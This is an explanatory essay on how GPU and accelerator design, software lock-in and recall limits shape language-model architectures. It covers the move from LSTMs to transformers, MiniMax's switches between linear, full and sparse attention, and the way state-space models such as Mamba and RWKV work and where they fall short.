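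Transformers fit GPUs much better in training than in use. During training, the chip processes thousands of tokens together, but when a model writes, it produces one token at a time. *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture* describes the memory system as the basic bottleneck in this phase. Companies can serve many users together to make better use of each weight, but for every new token the chip still has to read each user's own KV cache, which grows with the text. A recurrent model reads a fixed-size state instead, so on long texts it can suit the same chip better than a transformer does.

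### Why transformers replaced LSTMs

Modern language modelling has fully replaced its leading design only once, when it moved from LSTMs to transformers, and hardware was a major reason. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* notes that an LSTM also consists largely of matrix products, but an LSTM has to perform them in sequence. At each token it multiplies its current memory by a weight matrix and applies nonlinear functions to the result, and it can't begin the next token until it has finished. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 successive steps, each with a small product.

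In training, the whole text is available at once, and a transformer layer doesn't need its own output for one token to process the next. The software can therefore put the lists of numbers for all the tokens in a 1,000-token text into a single matrix and process them in one large matrix multiplication. An LSTM can get larger multiplications only by processing many texts at once, and *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) points out that memory limits how many fit when the texts are long.

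Chips even influenced the attention formula. Before 2017, researchers commonly used two ways of scoring how well a query matches a key. One multiplied the two, as transformers now do, and the other, additive attention, used a small neural network. Vaswani and colleagues chose multiplication because highly tuned matrix code made it run much faster and use less memory. However, additive attention gave better results when the keys were long. They suspected that large scores were the reason, so they added the division by √d_k that is now in the standard formula.

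The table compares the new design's translations with those of GNMT, Google's recurrent translation system, using BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones.

| Model | BLEU, English to German | BLEU, English to French | Training FLOPs, German | Training FLOPs, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| Transformer (base) | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
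| Transformer (big) | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The base Transformer took 12 hours to train on eight GPUs. It beat GNMT, Google's earlier translation system, at English-to-German translation with a seventh of the training compute, but did worse at English-to-French. The big Transformer took three and a half days to train and beat GNMT on both tasks, using the same amount of compute for German and a sixth as much for French.

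Vaswani and colleagues estimated these figures by multiplying the training time by the number of GPUs and by each GPU's estimated sustained speed. Eight GPUs at 9.5 trillion operations per second, for example, give 3.3 × 10^18 operations in 12 hours. This method counts waiting time as if the chips were computing, which inflates the estimate for a recurrent model that leaves its chips waiting. The figures therefore show that the transformer took less chip time to train on the hardware then available, but not that it needed less arithmetic.

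Other evidence suggests that the transformer would have beaten the LSTM on different chips too. Attention connects any two tokens directly, whereas an LSTM has to carry information through every token in between, which makes distant connections harder to learn on any hardware. That weakness largely explained why LSTMs fell further behind at larger sizes in the 2020 scaling study. The LSTM therefore probably didn't lose a hardware lottery in Hooker's sense, although the available chips made its defeat faster and more decisive.

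One of the transformer's original advantages has since reversed. An attention layer needs fewer operations than a recurrent layer only when the text has fewer tokens than there are numbers representing each token. For a 50-token sentence with 512 numbers per token, attention needs about a tenth as many operations. Kimi K3 uses 7,168 numbers per token, so full attention would need more operations than recurrence beyond about 7,000 tokens, and models now routinely process far longer texts.

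### Designs that need unusual operations

Capsule networks, a 2017 design for recognising images, are a clearer case of an idea that suited the hardware badly. Their basic units are small groups of neurons, and a procedure called routing by agreement determines which groups pass information to each other. Hooker explains that the design addressed known faults of standard image networks, such as trouble recognising rotated objects. Capsule networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

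*Machine Learning Systems Are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) traced the problem to kernels, the small programs that perform single operations on a chip. Engineers tune a few kernels by hand, and most other software relies on them. No existing kernel did what capsules needed.

A researcher could have a compiler generate a new kernel, but the results were often poor. In one test on an ordinary image operation, the generated code was eight times slower after an hour of automatic searching. One compiler did beat hand-tuned code after about 17 minutes, but a full model can need many kernels. It was easier and faster to rearrange the data to suit existing kernels, which meant copying about a hundred times more of it than necessary. If the arithmetic stays the same, moving a hundred times more data cuts arithmetic intensity a hundredfold, so a computation at 1,000 operations per byte would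 fall to 10, far below what an accelerator needs.

Barham and Isard argue that such problems sustain themselves because framework developers have little reason to support unusual operations that few programs use, and researchers avoid operations that run slowly. This is evidence that capsule networks were hard to test, but not that they were better, and Hooker takes no position on whether they were. Image recognition later moved from its standard design to transformers, but these run on the same tuned matrix kernels.

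In *The Grand Illusion* (2023), Mince, Dinh and colleagues measured how much even ordinary software depends on particular chips. From each of the three main libraries for building neural networks, PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, they took the 20 most-used functions and 50 others drawn at random from every level of popularity. Removing duplicates and functions they couldn't test left 63 to 65 per library. They adapted the libraries' own tests, ran them on a GPU and a TPU, and timed each test three times.

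| Library | Functions that failed at least partly on the GPU | Functions that failed at least partly on the TPU | Functions that ran slower on the TPU than on the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

The JAX results show that the TPU itself was not the problem. JAX's developers designed it with TPUs in mind, and nearly all of its functions ran faster there. In PyTorch, 81% of functions became more than ten times slower on the TPU. The largest slowdown was in a sorting function, which went from 0.16 milliseconds to 948 milliseconds, about 6,000 times as long.

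The most common cause of failure was that nobody had written the operation for that chip, which accounted for more than 60% of failures in TensorFlow and JAX. In PyTorch, over 30% of failures came from number formats that the chip or its software did not support. On the TPU, 46% of PyTorch's 20 most popular functions failed, about the same share as in the whole sample. A newer GPU hardly changed the failure rates.

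The slowdowns overstate what a developer would face in a real training run. Mince and colleagues acknowledge that their tests were very short, whereas training runs for weeks, so fixed overheads such as compiling code and transferring data took up much of the measured time. The library versions are also several years old. The failures matter more than the slowdowns for new architectures, because the functions that failed were established ones in libraries with millions of users. A new kind of layer starts with no kernels, and a developer that uses both GPUs and TPUs has to get it working well on each.

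### Chips designed for transformers

Chip designers add to the transformer's advantage when they optimise for the models people already run. Hooker estimated that a new generation of chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. It makes economic sense only if people use it for more than three years. Designers therefore prefer operations they expect to remain popular, and Hooker called matrix multiplication a safe target. *Cloud TPU Codesign*, a 2019 Google presentation at the Hot Chips conference, lists machine-learning research as the guide to which operations a TPU should accelerate.

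NVIDIA designed Rubin to speed up specific parts of the transformer as well as general matrix products. Softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, relies on exponentials, and these had become a bottleneck as the matrix units got faster. Each of Rubin's processing units computes 16-bit exponentials at four times the rate of the original Blackwell, the previous generation, and 32-bit ones at twice the rate. Rubin can also compress the attention scores by keeping two out of every four, which reduces the softmax work and the multiplication by the values that follows. ServeTheHome, reporting from Hot Chips in 2026, describes similar savings in the rest of the transformer block.

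These features speed up attention, so a developer has less to gain by replacing it. Linear attention usually has no softmax, so it doesn't benefit from faster exponentials, though it does benefit from Rubin's faster matrix units.

The same process can also help a new design once enough developers use it. Rubin has a feature that fetches expert weights faster in mixture-of-experts models, a design that was uncommon in leading models a few years ago. In 2020, Hooker expected chips to improve their support for sparsity (skipping zeros) and low-precision numbers, because both helped existing networks. NVIDIA has since added support for both. Chip makers follow changes in architecture after a delay, which favours designs that run well enough on existing chips to become popular first.

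Etched made the most extreme bet on the transformer. In 2024 it announced Sohu, a chip with the transformer's structure built into its circuits, which could not run LSTMs or older image networks. Etched said the chips would be "useless" if state-space models or another new architecture replaced transformers. If such chips had become common, a rival architecture running on GPUs would have had to outperform transformers running on much faster hardware.

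Etched has since broadened its plans from transformers to inference (running finished models) in general, according to Kleiner Perkins, one of its investors. Sequoia Capital, another investor, reports in *Partnering with Etched* that the company's first cluster of chips ran a wide range of frontier models. This is weak evidence that the chips are flexible, since nearly all frontier models use attention. Etched shipped its first rack in July 2026, to the trading firm Jane Street, according to VCAonline's *Etched Raises $700M at a $21B Valuation*, so its chips have had little chance so far to lock out other designs.

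### How much freedom the chips leave

A good objection to the whole hardware argument is that GPUs are general enough to run any design that consists mostly of large matrix products. Etched's criticism of GPUs provides some evidence for this. The company estimated that only 3.3% of the transistors in NVIDIA's H100 multiply matrices, and complained that most of the chip's area goes to making it programmable. That programmability allows the chip to run unfamiliar architectures. The Olmo Hybrid experiment also supports the objection, since the hybrid trained about as fast as the transformer.

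Linear attention avoids the LSTM's problem because its state is simpler to update. An LSTM passes its state through nonlinear functions at every token, so the software must compute the states one at a time. In the simplest form of linear attention, each token only adds a term to the state. The software can therefore use matrix products to calculate the combined contribution of a block of tokens, and carry only the total over to the next block. A later version of Mamba uses matrix products in a similar way.

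The objection is largely right about the designs that now compete with attention. Hardware helps explain their form, but it can't explain why labs were slow to adopt hybrids that already ran well on GPUs. The objection is less convincing for designs that nobody has managed to express as matrix products. Researchers may have dropped some good ideas of this kind after a few experiments ran slowly, and published papers would contain very little about them.

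For safety, the most important difference is between recurrence through depth and recurrence through time. A looped transformer suits GPUs because each pass through its layers handles all the tokens of a training text together. Running 20 layers three times takes about as much arithmetic as running 60 layers once, but requires storing only a third as many layer weights. A model like COCONUT feeds internal results from one position into the next, so, as in an LSTM, each step has to wait for the one before, even in training. Labs therefore have a hardware reason to avoid hidden recurrence through time in pretraining, but not hidden recurrence through depth. The obstacle is smaller in reinforcement learning, where models already generate their practice answers one token at a time.

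## The cost of switching inside a lab, and MiniMax's reversals

A design that runs well on existing chips can still be expensive to adopt, because a lab has built its software, tests and engineers' experience around the old one. Lock-in is this cost of switching, and it exists even when the new design is better. Poor hardware fit makes every run more expensive, whereas a lab pays for lock-in mostly once, when it switches. The earlier break-even calculation used an illustrative $50 million for this cost.

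Part of the lock-in affects the whole field. Even a new lab with no software of its own would build on public software, most of which assumes full attention.

The Chinese developer MiniMax is the best-documented case. It changed its attention mechanism twice in 17 months and published its reasons.

| Model | Release | Attention | Parameters (used per token) | Longest text, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
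| Text-01 | January 2025 | Linear in seven of every eight layers | 456 billion (45.9 billion) | 1 million in training |
| M1 | June 2025 | Same as Text-01 | 456 billion (45.9 billion) | 1 million |
| M2 | October 2025 | Full in every layer | 230 billion (9.8 billion) | 196,608 |
| M3 | June 2026 | Sparse | 428 billion (23 billion) | 1 million |
| M4 | December 2026 | Sparse in every layer | 2.74 trillion (66 billion) | 1 million |

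Size, data and post-training changed along with the attention.

### What cheaper attention saves

M2 shows how much memory full attention takes. For every token, it stores a key and a value in each of 62 layers, for each of 8 key-value heads. MiniMax used a head size of 128 both in Text-01 and in its later sparse-attention experiments. With that size and 16-bit numbers, the KV cache for one token takes

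2 × 62 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 253,952 bytes ≈ 0.25 MB

where the first 2 counts the key and the value and the last is the number of bytes per number. At 196,608 tokens, one user's cache takes about 50 GB. At a million tokens it would take 254 GB.

MiniMax designed Text-01 to run on a machine with eight GPUs and 640 GB of memory. Stored as 8-bit numbers, M2's weights would take up 230 GB of that, which leaves room for the caches of only eight users at full context length. Reading the cache for each new token also slows down text generation. One Rubin GPU needs about 2.6 milliseconds to read a 50 GB cache, but only 0.5 milliseconds to read the 9.8 billion parameters that M2 uses per token.

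Text-01 uses full attention in only 10 of its 80 layers, so its cache takes 0.04 MB per token, or 8 GB for a text of M2's maximum length. The 70 linear layers add a state of about 0.15 GB, regardless of the text's length. The same machine could hold Text-01 and the data for 22 users with texts that long, compared with two users if all 80 layers used full attention.

Linear attention also reduces computation. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), M1 needs about a quarter of the computation that DeepSeek's R1 needs to generate 100,000 tokens. MiniMax put the cost of renting 512 GPUs for M1's three weeks of reinforcement learning at $534,700. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Haohai Sun, M2's head of pretraining, says that saving computing power is practically the only reason to replace full attention.

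### What a lab has to rebuild

To get these savings, MiniMax had to write much of its own software. *MiniMax-01* (2025), the technical report on Text-01, describes a "complete redesign" of the training and inference frameworks, which was needed because the existing ones were mainly for softmax attention. The work began with training kernels for lightning attention, MiniMax's form of linear attention.

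Splitting the work between GPUs was harder. A million-token text is too long for one GPU, so each GPU processes a part of it. In full attention, the GPUs can pass keys and values around a ring while each works on its own part. In linear attention, a GPU needs the state from all the earlier parts, so under the existing method each GPU had to wait for the one before it. MiniMax changed the method so that every GPU first computes what its own part adds to the state. The GPUs then exchange these contributions, and each adds up those from the earlier parts. This requires more communication, but the GPUs no longer have to work one after another.

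Sun reports that linear attention is far more sensitive to precision than full attention, which causes trouble when inference uses low-precision formats. Full attention stores each key in the KV cache once, so rounding it to fewer bits introduces one small error, but a linear layer updates its state at every token, so rounding errors can accumulate.

Linear attention also complicates prefix caching. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions or the files of a software project. With full attention, the server can keep the keys and values for that text and reuse them up to wherever two requests diverge. A linear layer's state blends all the tokens so far, so the server can't recover an earlier state from a later one and has to save copies along the way. In Text-01, saving a copy every 512 tokens would take as much memory as the keys and values that the linear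 layers avoid storing. The server can save fewer copies by choosing points where requests are likely to diverge, such as the end of a turn, but engineers have to write and tune the software for this.

Speculative decoding has a similar problem. In this technique, a small module drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. If the model rejects the last three, a transformer's software deletes their keys and values. A linear layer has already mixed those tokens into its state, so the software must restore an older copy of the state or redo the update.

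Reinforcement learning depends on all of this software, because the model generates huge numbers of practice answers. One program usually generates the answers and another does the training, and the two should assign the same probability to each token. In M1, the probabilities differed enough to stop the rewards from growing. MiniMax traced the mismatch to the output layer and fixed it by using 32-bit numbers there. Every language model has an output layer, so linear attention may not have been the cause, although MiniMax hadn't seen the problem in smaller models with softmax attention.

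Once a lab has tuned its reinforcement learning for one design, switching to another takes more work. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the technical report on M2, describes a system that merges practice answers that share an opening and processes that opening only once, which made training up to 40 times faster. The system also uses speculative decoding and a shared pool of KV caches. Engineers could write equivalents for linear attention, but would have to redo all of this work.

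Staff also have to relearn settings they take for granted. Most of M1's gradients, the numbers that determine how training adjusts each parameter, were smaller than 10^−14. The usual optimiser divides each step by the typical gradient size plus a small constant, by default 10^−8. With gradients of 10^−14, that constant makes the steps about a million times too small, so MiniMax lowered it to 10^−15. Gradients could also explode when MiniMax lengthened the training texts too quickly. MiniMax blamed lightning attention's different rates of forgetting in early and late layers, and lengthened the texts in four stages instead.

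### Why the tests missed the problem

MiniMax tested its hybrid fairly thoroughly before building Text-01. It trained models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters with full, linear and hybrid attention. The purely linear models did badly at finding a planted fact in a long text, but the hybrids did better than the models with full attention. MiniMax then compared two mixture-of-experts models with 28 billion parameters, one hybrid and one with full attention, each trained on a trillion tokens. The hybrid scored 32.2 on the reasoning test BBH, against 28.2 for full attention, and 49.5 on MMLU, against 49.3.

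In the fitted scaling curves, the hybrid had a lower loss than full attention for the same computing power, but its advantage shrank as computing power grew. The fitted exponent was −0.0763 for the hybrid and −0.0798 for full attention, so each tenfold increase in computing power raised the ratio of the hybrid's loss to full attention's by about 0.8%. This was only a small warning, because the difference in exponents is small and the fits left out the irreducible loss, so MiniMax had little reason to stop.

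The larger model, however, had "clear deficits" in multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining facts from several places, such as finding which function a program calls in one file and then which setting that function reads in another. The small models could hardly have revealed this weakness. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 28-billion-parameter hybrid scored 6.8% and its full-attention counterpart 4.6%, which is too low to show whether an architecture limits long reasoning.

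MiniMax then built new tests for multi-hop reasoning and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. Sun did not know whether this would hold at a larger scale or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses, because MiniMax hadn't run those experiments. The training data also kept changing, and Sun warned that an experiment run on last month's data could give the opposite result on today's.

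Small differences in quality are also hard to detect. Suppose two models each solve about half of a set of tasks, and one is better by two percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a lab needs about 10,000 independent tasks per model. It can easily run that many multiple-choice questions. But an agent's attempt at a programming task can run to almost 200,000 tokens, and SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of this kind, has only 500 tasks. A lab therefore needs a lot of computing power to find out whether a more efficient design is good enough.

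### M2's return to full attention

The M2 report says MiniMax returned to full attention because it had found no efficient alternative that reliably matched it in reasoning, coding and agent work, and because the software for linear and sparse attention was less mature. LMSYS's *No Free Lunch* (2025), a post that the developers of the serving software SGLang published with MiniMax, adds that software and hardware were increasingly optimised for full attention. It describes the decision as pragmatic and "not a rejection" of more efficient attention.

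The report gives no figures for the linear hybrid's multi-hop deficit. Its measurements are of a different hybrid, which MiniMax tried while developing M2. MiniMax took a model with full attention and replaced some of that attention with sliding-window attention, in which each token draws only on nearby text. It then continued pretraining for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
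|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| MTOB, translating from English into a rare language with reference texts in the prompt | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming), after fine-tuning | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-bench retail (multi-turn customer service), after fine-tuning | 62.3 | 67.5 |
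| τ²-bench telecom (multi-turn customer service), after fine-tuning | 32.5 | 21.0 |

A lab that checked only MMLU, MATH and the shorter RULER test would have concluded that the hybrid lost no performance. The losses appeared in long texts, with an 18-point drop on RULER, and in some agent tasks. The agent results are weaker evidence than the RULER drop. The hybrid did better on one of the two multi-turn customer-service tests and worse on the other, and the programming gap of 4.5 points is less than one and a half standard errors if each model tried each task once. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, also reads the results as more nuanced than a simple win for full attention.

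Sun attributes the failure to important attention patterns that form early in pretraining. Some heads learn to fetch distant information, and others find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Continued training could hardly change these patterns once sliding windows cut the heads off from distant text. MiniMax tried to identify the important heads and leave them with full attention, but couldn't find them all.

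If Sun is right, the experiment partly measured lock-in, meaning how hard it is to convert a model trained with full attention to sliding windows. A model trained with sliding windows from the start might have learned to put its long-range patterns in the remaining full-attention layers. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), which describes a Xiaomi model, provides some support for this. Its sliding-window hybrids matched or beat full attention once each head could learn to give little or no weight to any token. MiniMax had tried adding a special token for a similar purpose without success, and Sun denies that this was the issue.

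### Sparse attention in M3 and M4

M2's full attention became a handicap as agents began to work with longer texts. When it announced M3, MiniMax said full attention had an "inherent flaw": computation grows with the square of the text's length. M3 uses sparse attention instead of going back to linear attention. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that keeps softmax attention, to reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible, but limits how much of the text each token draws on.

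Their method divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens. A small extra component, the index, scores every earlier token against the current one and gives each block the score of its highest-scoring token. Each group of heads then keeps 16 blocks, always including the current block, and runs ordinary attention on those 2,048 tokens. The usual training signal can't pass through this selection, so the developers train the index separately to imitate the weights of the main attention.

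For the 64 query heads and 4 key-value heads in their experiments, the attention arithmetic for one token in a text of N tokens is roughly

full: 2 × 64 × 128 × N = 16,384 N

sparse: 4 × 128 × N + 4 × 64 × 128 × 2,048 ≈ 512 N + 67 million

This assumes that the index also uses keys of 128 numbers, an assumption that reproduces the published 28.4-fold reduction at about a million tokens. The index, which is the first term of the sparse formula, still scans the whole text, so the reduction can never exceed 32-fold. Measured speedups on H800 GPUs were smaller, at 14.2 times for reading a prompt and 7.6 times for writing. The server must still keep the whole KV cache, because a later token may select any block.

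Lai and colleagues compared three models with 109 billion parameters, each trained on 3 trillion tokens. The first used full attention and scored 67.0 on MMLU. The second used sparse attention almost from the start and scored 67.2. The third switched to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens and scored 66.8. After further training on long texts, the third model stayed within a point of the full-attention model on two collections of 128,000-token tests, though it scored 2.1 points lower on a group of retrieval tasks.

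Equal scores on such tests had misled MiniMax before. This time Lai and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted text from agent tasks, and found almost no difference. The successful conversion fits Sun's explanation of the earlier failure, because sparse attention lets every head attend to distant text when the index selects it.

Switching to sparse attention still took work outside MiniMax. vLLM's developers, who maintain a program for serving models, had to make the new attention compatible with prefix caching, speculative decoding and a low-precision format. They had initial support ready on the day MiniMax released M3, which suggests that this kind of change involves much less lock-in than linear attention did.

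MiniMax released M4 on 3 December 2026, keeping sparse attention and extending it to all 68 attention layers. According to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026), M4 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 19 for M3. The linear hybrid Kimi K3.1 Pro also scored 47, down from 55 in October, probably because the testing firm revised the index. M4 cost $1.74 per task in these tests and K3.1 Pro cost $3.68, though the difference depends on prices and the number of tokens each model writes as well as on architecture.

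### Lock-in or inferior quality

MiniMax never quantified how much worse its linear hybrid performed, but many people took M2 as proof that more efficient attention doesn't work. VentureBeat's *minimax teases upcoming m3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* described MiniMax's results against both linear and windowed attention as definitive, which is too strong for the linear hybrid.

*Trouble in LA LA Land* (Scholak, 2025), the best-argued dissent, appeared within days of MiniMax's explanation. Scholak, whose team builds hybrids, blamed the retreat mainly on immature tools. Scholak had run into the same problems: kernels that failed to build, software versions that crashed when used together, and serving programs without prefix caching or speculative decoding. Scholak also pointed out that M2 keeps its reasoning from earlier turns, so its context grows long and it needs efficient attention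 more than most models do.

Scholak also argued that MiniMax hadn't tried the best way to choose which layers keep full attention. NVIDIA's Jet-Nemotron finds the arrangement by automatic search, and NVIDIA reported large speedups without a loss of quality. But those models have only 2 to 4 billion parameters, and Scholak conceded that full attention was the safe choice at M2's size. (Scholak also wrote that MiniMax had converted M2 to lightning attention, whereas the M2 report describes a conversion to sliding windows.)

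Lightning attention itself may have been a weak point. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) writes its update as

S_t = γ S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

where S is the state, and k and v are the key and value of the new token. The decay factor γ is fixed for each head, so an important name fades as fast as a comma. If γ is 0.999, for example, less than 0.01% of a token's contribution remains after 10,000 tokens. In Mamba-2, a newer recurrent layer, γ varies from token to token, so the model can learn to hold on to what matters. Text-01 also had full attention in only one layer in eight, while the more successful Olmo Hybrid kept it in one layer in four. On the other hand, lightning attention was the best overall of the three kinds of linear attention that MiniMax tried in small hybrids.

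By October 2025, MiniMax had already built linear-attention kernels, a way to split long texts between GPUs, its own prefix caching and a working reinforcement-learning system. That investment was a reason to keep linear attention, so it can't explain why MiniMax returned to full attention. The return suggests that the loss of quality was real, or at least that MiniMax believed it was.

Field-wide lock-in probably contributed too. While MiniMax maintained its own software, everyone else was improving the software for full attention, so MiniMax faced the same disadvantage with every new model. An experiment could separate this effect from model quality by training both designs from scratch on the same data, at M2's size and with equally mature software, and comparing them on long agent tasks. MiniMax published no such comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro's later results make it unlikely that linear hybrids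 are inherently much worse than full attention, so MiniMax's reversal is evidence mainly against its own 2025 version.

Lock-in is easier to see in the choice of sparse attention for M3. Lai and colleagues say they kept softmax partly so they could reuse existing software and hardware, and their method can convert an already trained model. In their experiment, the conversion took 400 billion tokens, or 13% of the training budget. A lab that can get most of the savings this way has much less reason to adopt a new architecture, even one that might be better in the long run.

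## Where the alternatives to attention fall short

The simplest reason for a lab to keep attention is that the alternatives produce models that are worse in some ways. Models with no attention match transformers of the same size on many standard tests, but they are much worse at retrieving exact details from earlier text, such as one phone number from a long list. This matters to labs because a coding agent that gets a function's name slightly wrong writes code that doesn't run. Transformers also have a weakness, which is tracking things that change many times, but they can often get around it by writing down intermediate steps.

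### How a state-space model works

Where attention keeps a key and a value for every earlier token, a state-space layer keeps a state of fixed size and updates it at each token. Sieber, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Differences in Foundation Models*, give the general form. The layer first updates its state:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

Here x_t is one number from the current token's list, and h_t is the state (a list of 128 numbers, for example). A_t sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, and B_t sets how the new input enters the state. The layer then computes its output, y_t, which without a minor term is

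y_t = C_t h_t

where C_t sets what the layer reads out. Each layer runs thousands of these updates in parallel.

Suppose the state is a single number, A is 0.9, and B and C are 1. An input of 5 raises the state from 0 to 5. If the next two inputs are zero, the state falls to 4.5 and then 4.05. Early state-space models used the same A, B and C for every token, so information about names faded from the state as fast as information about filler words. The same happens in MiniMax's lightning attention.

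Mamba, which appeared in 2023, computes B, C and a step size Δ from the current token, and the step size determines A_t:

A_t = e^(Δ_t A), with A negative

The layer also multiplies the new input by the step size, Δ_t. If A is −1, a token with a step size of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state and adds its input at 1% strength. A token with a step size of 2 keeps only 14% and adds its input at double strength. Training can therefore teach the layer to skip filler and store names, which is called selection. But because one number controls both writing and forgetting, a strong write also erases much of the old state.

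Mamba-2 simplifies A_t to a single number α_t per head, so that the whole state shrinks by the same factor. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, explain how this turns the recurrence into matrix products. With the step size folded into B, the output for the third token is

y_3 = (C_3·B_3) x_3 + α_3 (C_3·B_2) x_2 + α_3 α_2 (C_3·B_1) x_1

This is attention without the softmax. C acts as the query, B as the key and x as the value, and the α factors shrink the contribution of older tokens. Software can therefore compute it block by block, like other linear attention. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original Mamba was almost three times slower when NVIDIA researchers trained both versions with 8 billion parameters.

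RWKV, an open-source family of recurrent models, now uses very similar updates. The letters stand for receptance, weight, key and value, which the project describes as the main parameters. In *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write the various designs in a common notation, where S is the state matrix and k and v are the current token's key and value.

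| Design | Update | How old content leaves the state |
|---|---|---|
| Basic linear attention | S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ | It never does |
| RWKV-5 | S_t = S_(t−1) diag(w) + v_t k_tᵀ | Each channel fades at its own fixed rate |
| RWKV-6 | S_t = S_(t−1) diag(w_t) + v_t k_tᵀ | Each channel fades at a rate that depends on the token |
| Mamba-2 | S_t = w_t S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ | Everything in a head fades at one rate, which depends on the token |
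| Gated DeltaNet | S_t = w_t S_(t−1)(I − a_t k_t k_tᵀ) + a_t v_t k_tᵀ | As in Mamba-2, and the new value also replaces the old one under the same key |

Peng and colleagues call decay a blunt tool because it can't remove the value stored under one particular key. Gated DeltaNet uses the delta rule, which makes this kind of targeted removal possible. If a text places Anna in Paris and later in Rome, the rule can remove "Paris" from Anna's key and leave other people's locations mostly unchanged. RWKV-7 extends this by letting the model remove content under one key and write under another.

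### Why a fixed-size state has to forget

In a small example, the model's state is two numbers. To store a key and its value, the model multiplies the key by the value and adds the result to the state. To look up a key, it multiplies the key by the state entry by entry and adds up the products. The first two keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with values 3 and 5. The state is then (3, 5), and both lookups are correct.

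A third pair has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 10. Storing it by simple addition changes the state to (9, 13). The delta rule first looks up the new key, gets 5.8, and adds only the missing 4.2 times the key, which changes the state to (5.52, 8.36).

| Key | Correct value | Lookup after simple addition | Lookup after the delta rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 9 | 5.52 |
| (0, 1) | 5 | 13 | 8.36 |
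| (0.6, 0.8) | 10 | 15.8 | 10 |

The delta rule stores the newest pair correctly and distorts the others less, but it can't keep all three intact. Two keys of two numbers each can be perpendicular, so that looking up one returns nothing from the other, but a third key must overlap with at least one of them. With keys of 128 numbers, the same problem arises at the 129th pair. Full attention avoids it by storing each pair separately in a KV cache that grows with each new pair.

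A cleverer way of storing the pairs would only postpone the failure. A state of m bits can take 2^m different values. If there are more possible texts than that, some of them must leave the model in the same state, and it will then continue them in the same way. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, use this argument to prove a limit on copying. For random texts of L tokens from a vocabulary of D, a model whose state can take |S| values fails to copy the text with a probability of more than

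1 − |S| / D^L

A state of 1,000 values at 16 bits each holds 16,000 bits. A random ten-digit phone number contains about 33.2 bits, so the state can hold at most 481 of them, even if it doesn't have to store the names or their order. For a phone book of 600 numbers, there are 10^6,000 possible books but only about 10^4,816 possible states, so no training method could make the model recall every number in more than a tiny fraction of those books.

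Jelassi and colleagues also prove that a transformer with two layers can copy very long random texts. It finds the previous occurrence of the last few tokens and copies the token that came next. The network needs to grow only with the logarithm of the text's length, though its KV cache grows in proportion to the length itself. Sieber and colleagues show that a recurrence of this kind would need an infinitely large state to reproduce softmax attention exactly.

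### Copying and recall in experiments

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of letters. With strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba to learn the task. They also trained models on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on longer ones. Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters, while a transformer with a specially chosen position encoding stayed nearly perfect up to 1,000 letters.

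One study compared published Pythia transformers with Mamba models in a similar range of sizes, all trained on the same text. Given a phone book of at least 70 entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters found the right number more often than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Yet the Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting ordinary text, so a lab that judged the models by pretraining loss alone would have preferred Mamba.

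*Zoology* (2023) helps explain how the loss can hide such a weakness. It compares attention with gated convolutions, an attention-free design that mixes tokens with learned filters, in models of 70 to 360 million parameters. On average, 82% of the gap in quality came from associative recall, which means predicting a token by recalling an earlier pairing in the text. There was no gap on the other tokens.

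In a much larger comparison, Waleffe and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba-2 models of about 8 billion parameters on the same data, once with 1.1 trillion tokens and once with 3.5 trillion.

| Test | Transformer | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five common-sense and science tests, 3.5 trillion tokens | 68.1 | 70.6 |
| MMLU with five worked examples, 1.1 trillion tokens | 46.3 | 29.2 |
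| MMLU with five worked examples, 3.5 trillion tokens | 50.1 | 48.7 |
| Phone-book lookup | Nearly perfect up to 4,096 tokens | Errors beyond about 500 tokens |

Results on the knowledge test MMLU show the risk of judging a design too early. After the shorter training run, Mamba-2 scored far below the transformer. But when the researchers removed the lettered options and scored the text of each answer instead, Mamba-2 got 37.7 and the transformer 37.3 without worked examples. Mamba-2's low score on the lettered version therefore reflected trouble matching answers to their letters rather than a lack of knowledge, and most of that gap disappeared in the longer run.

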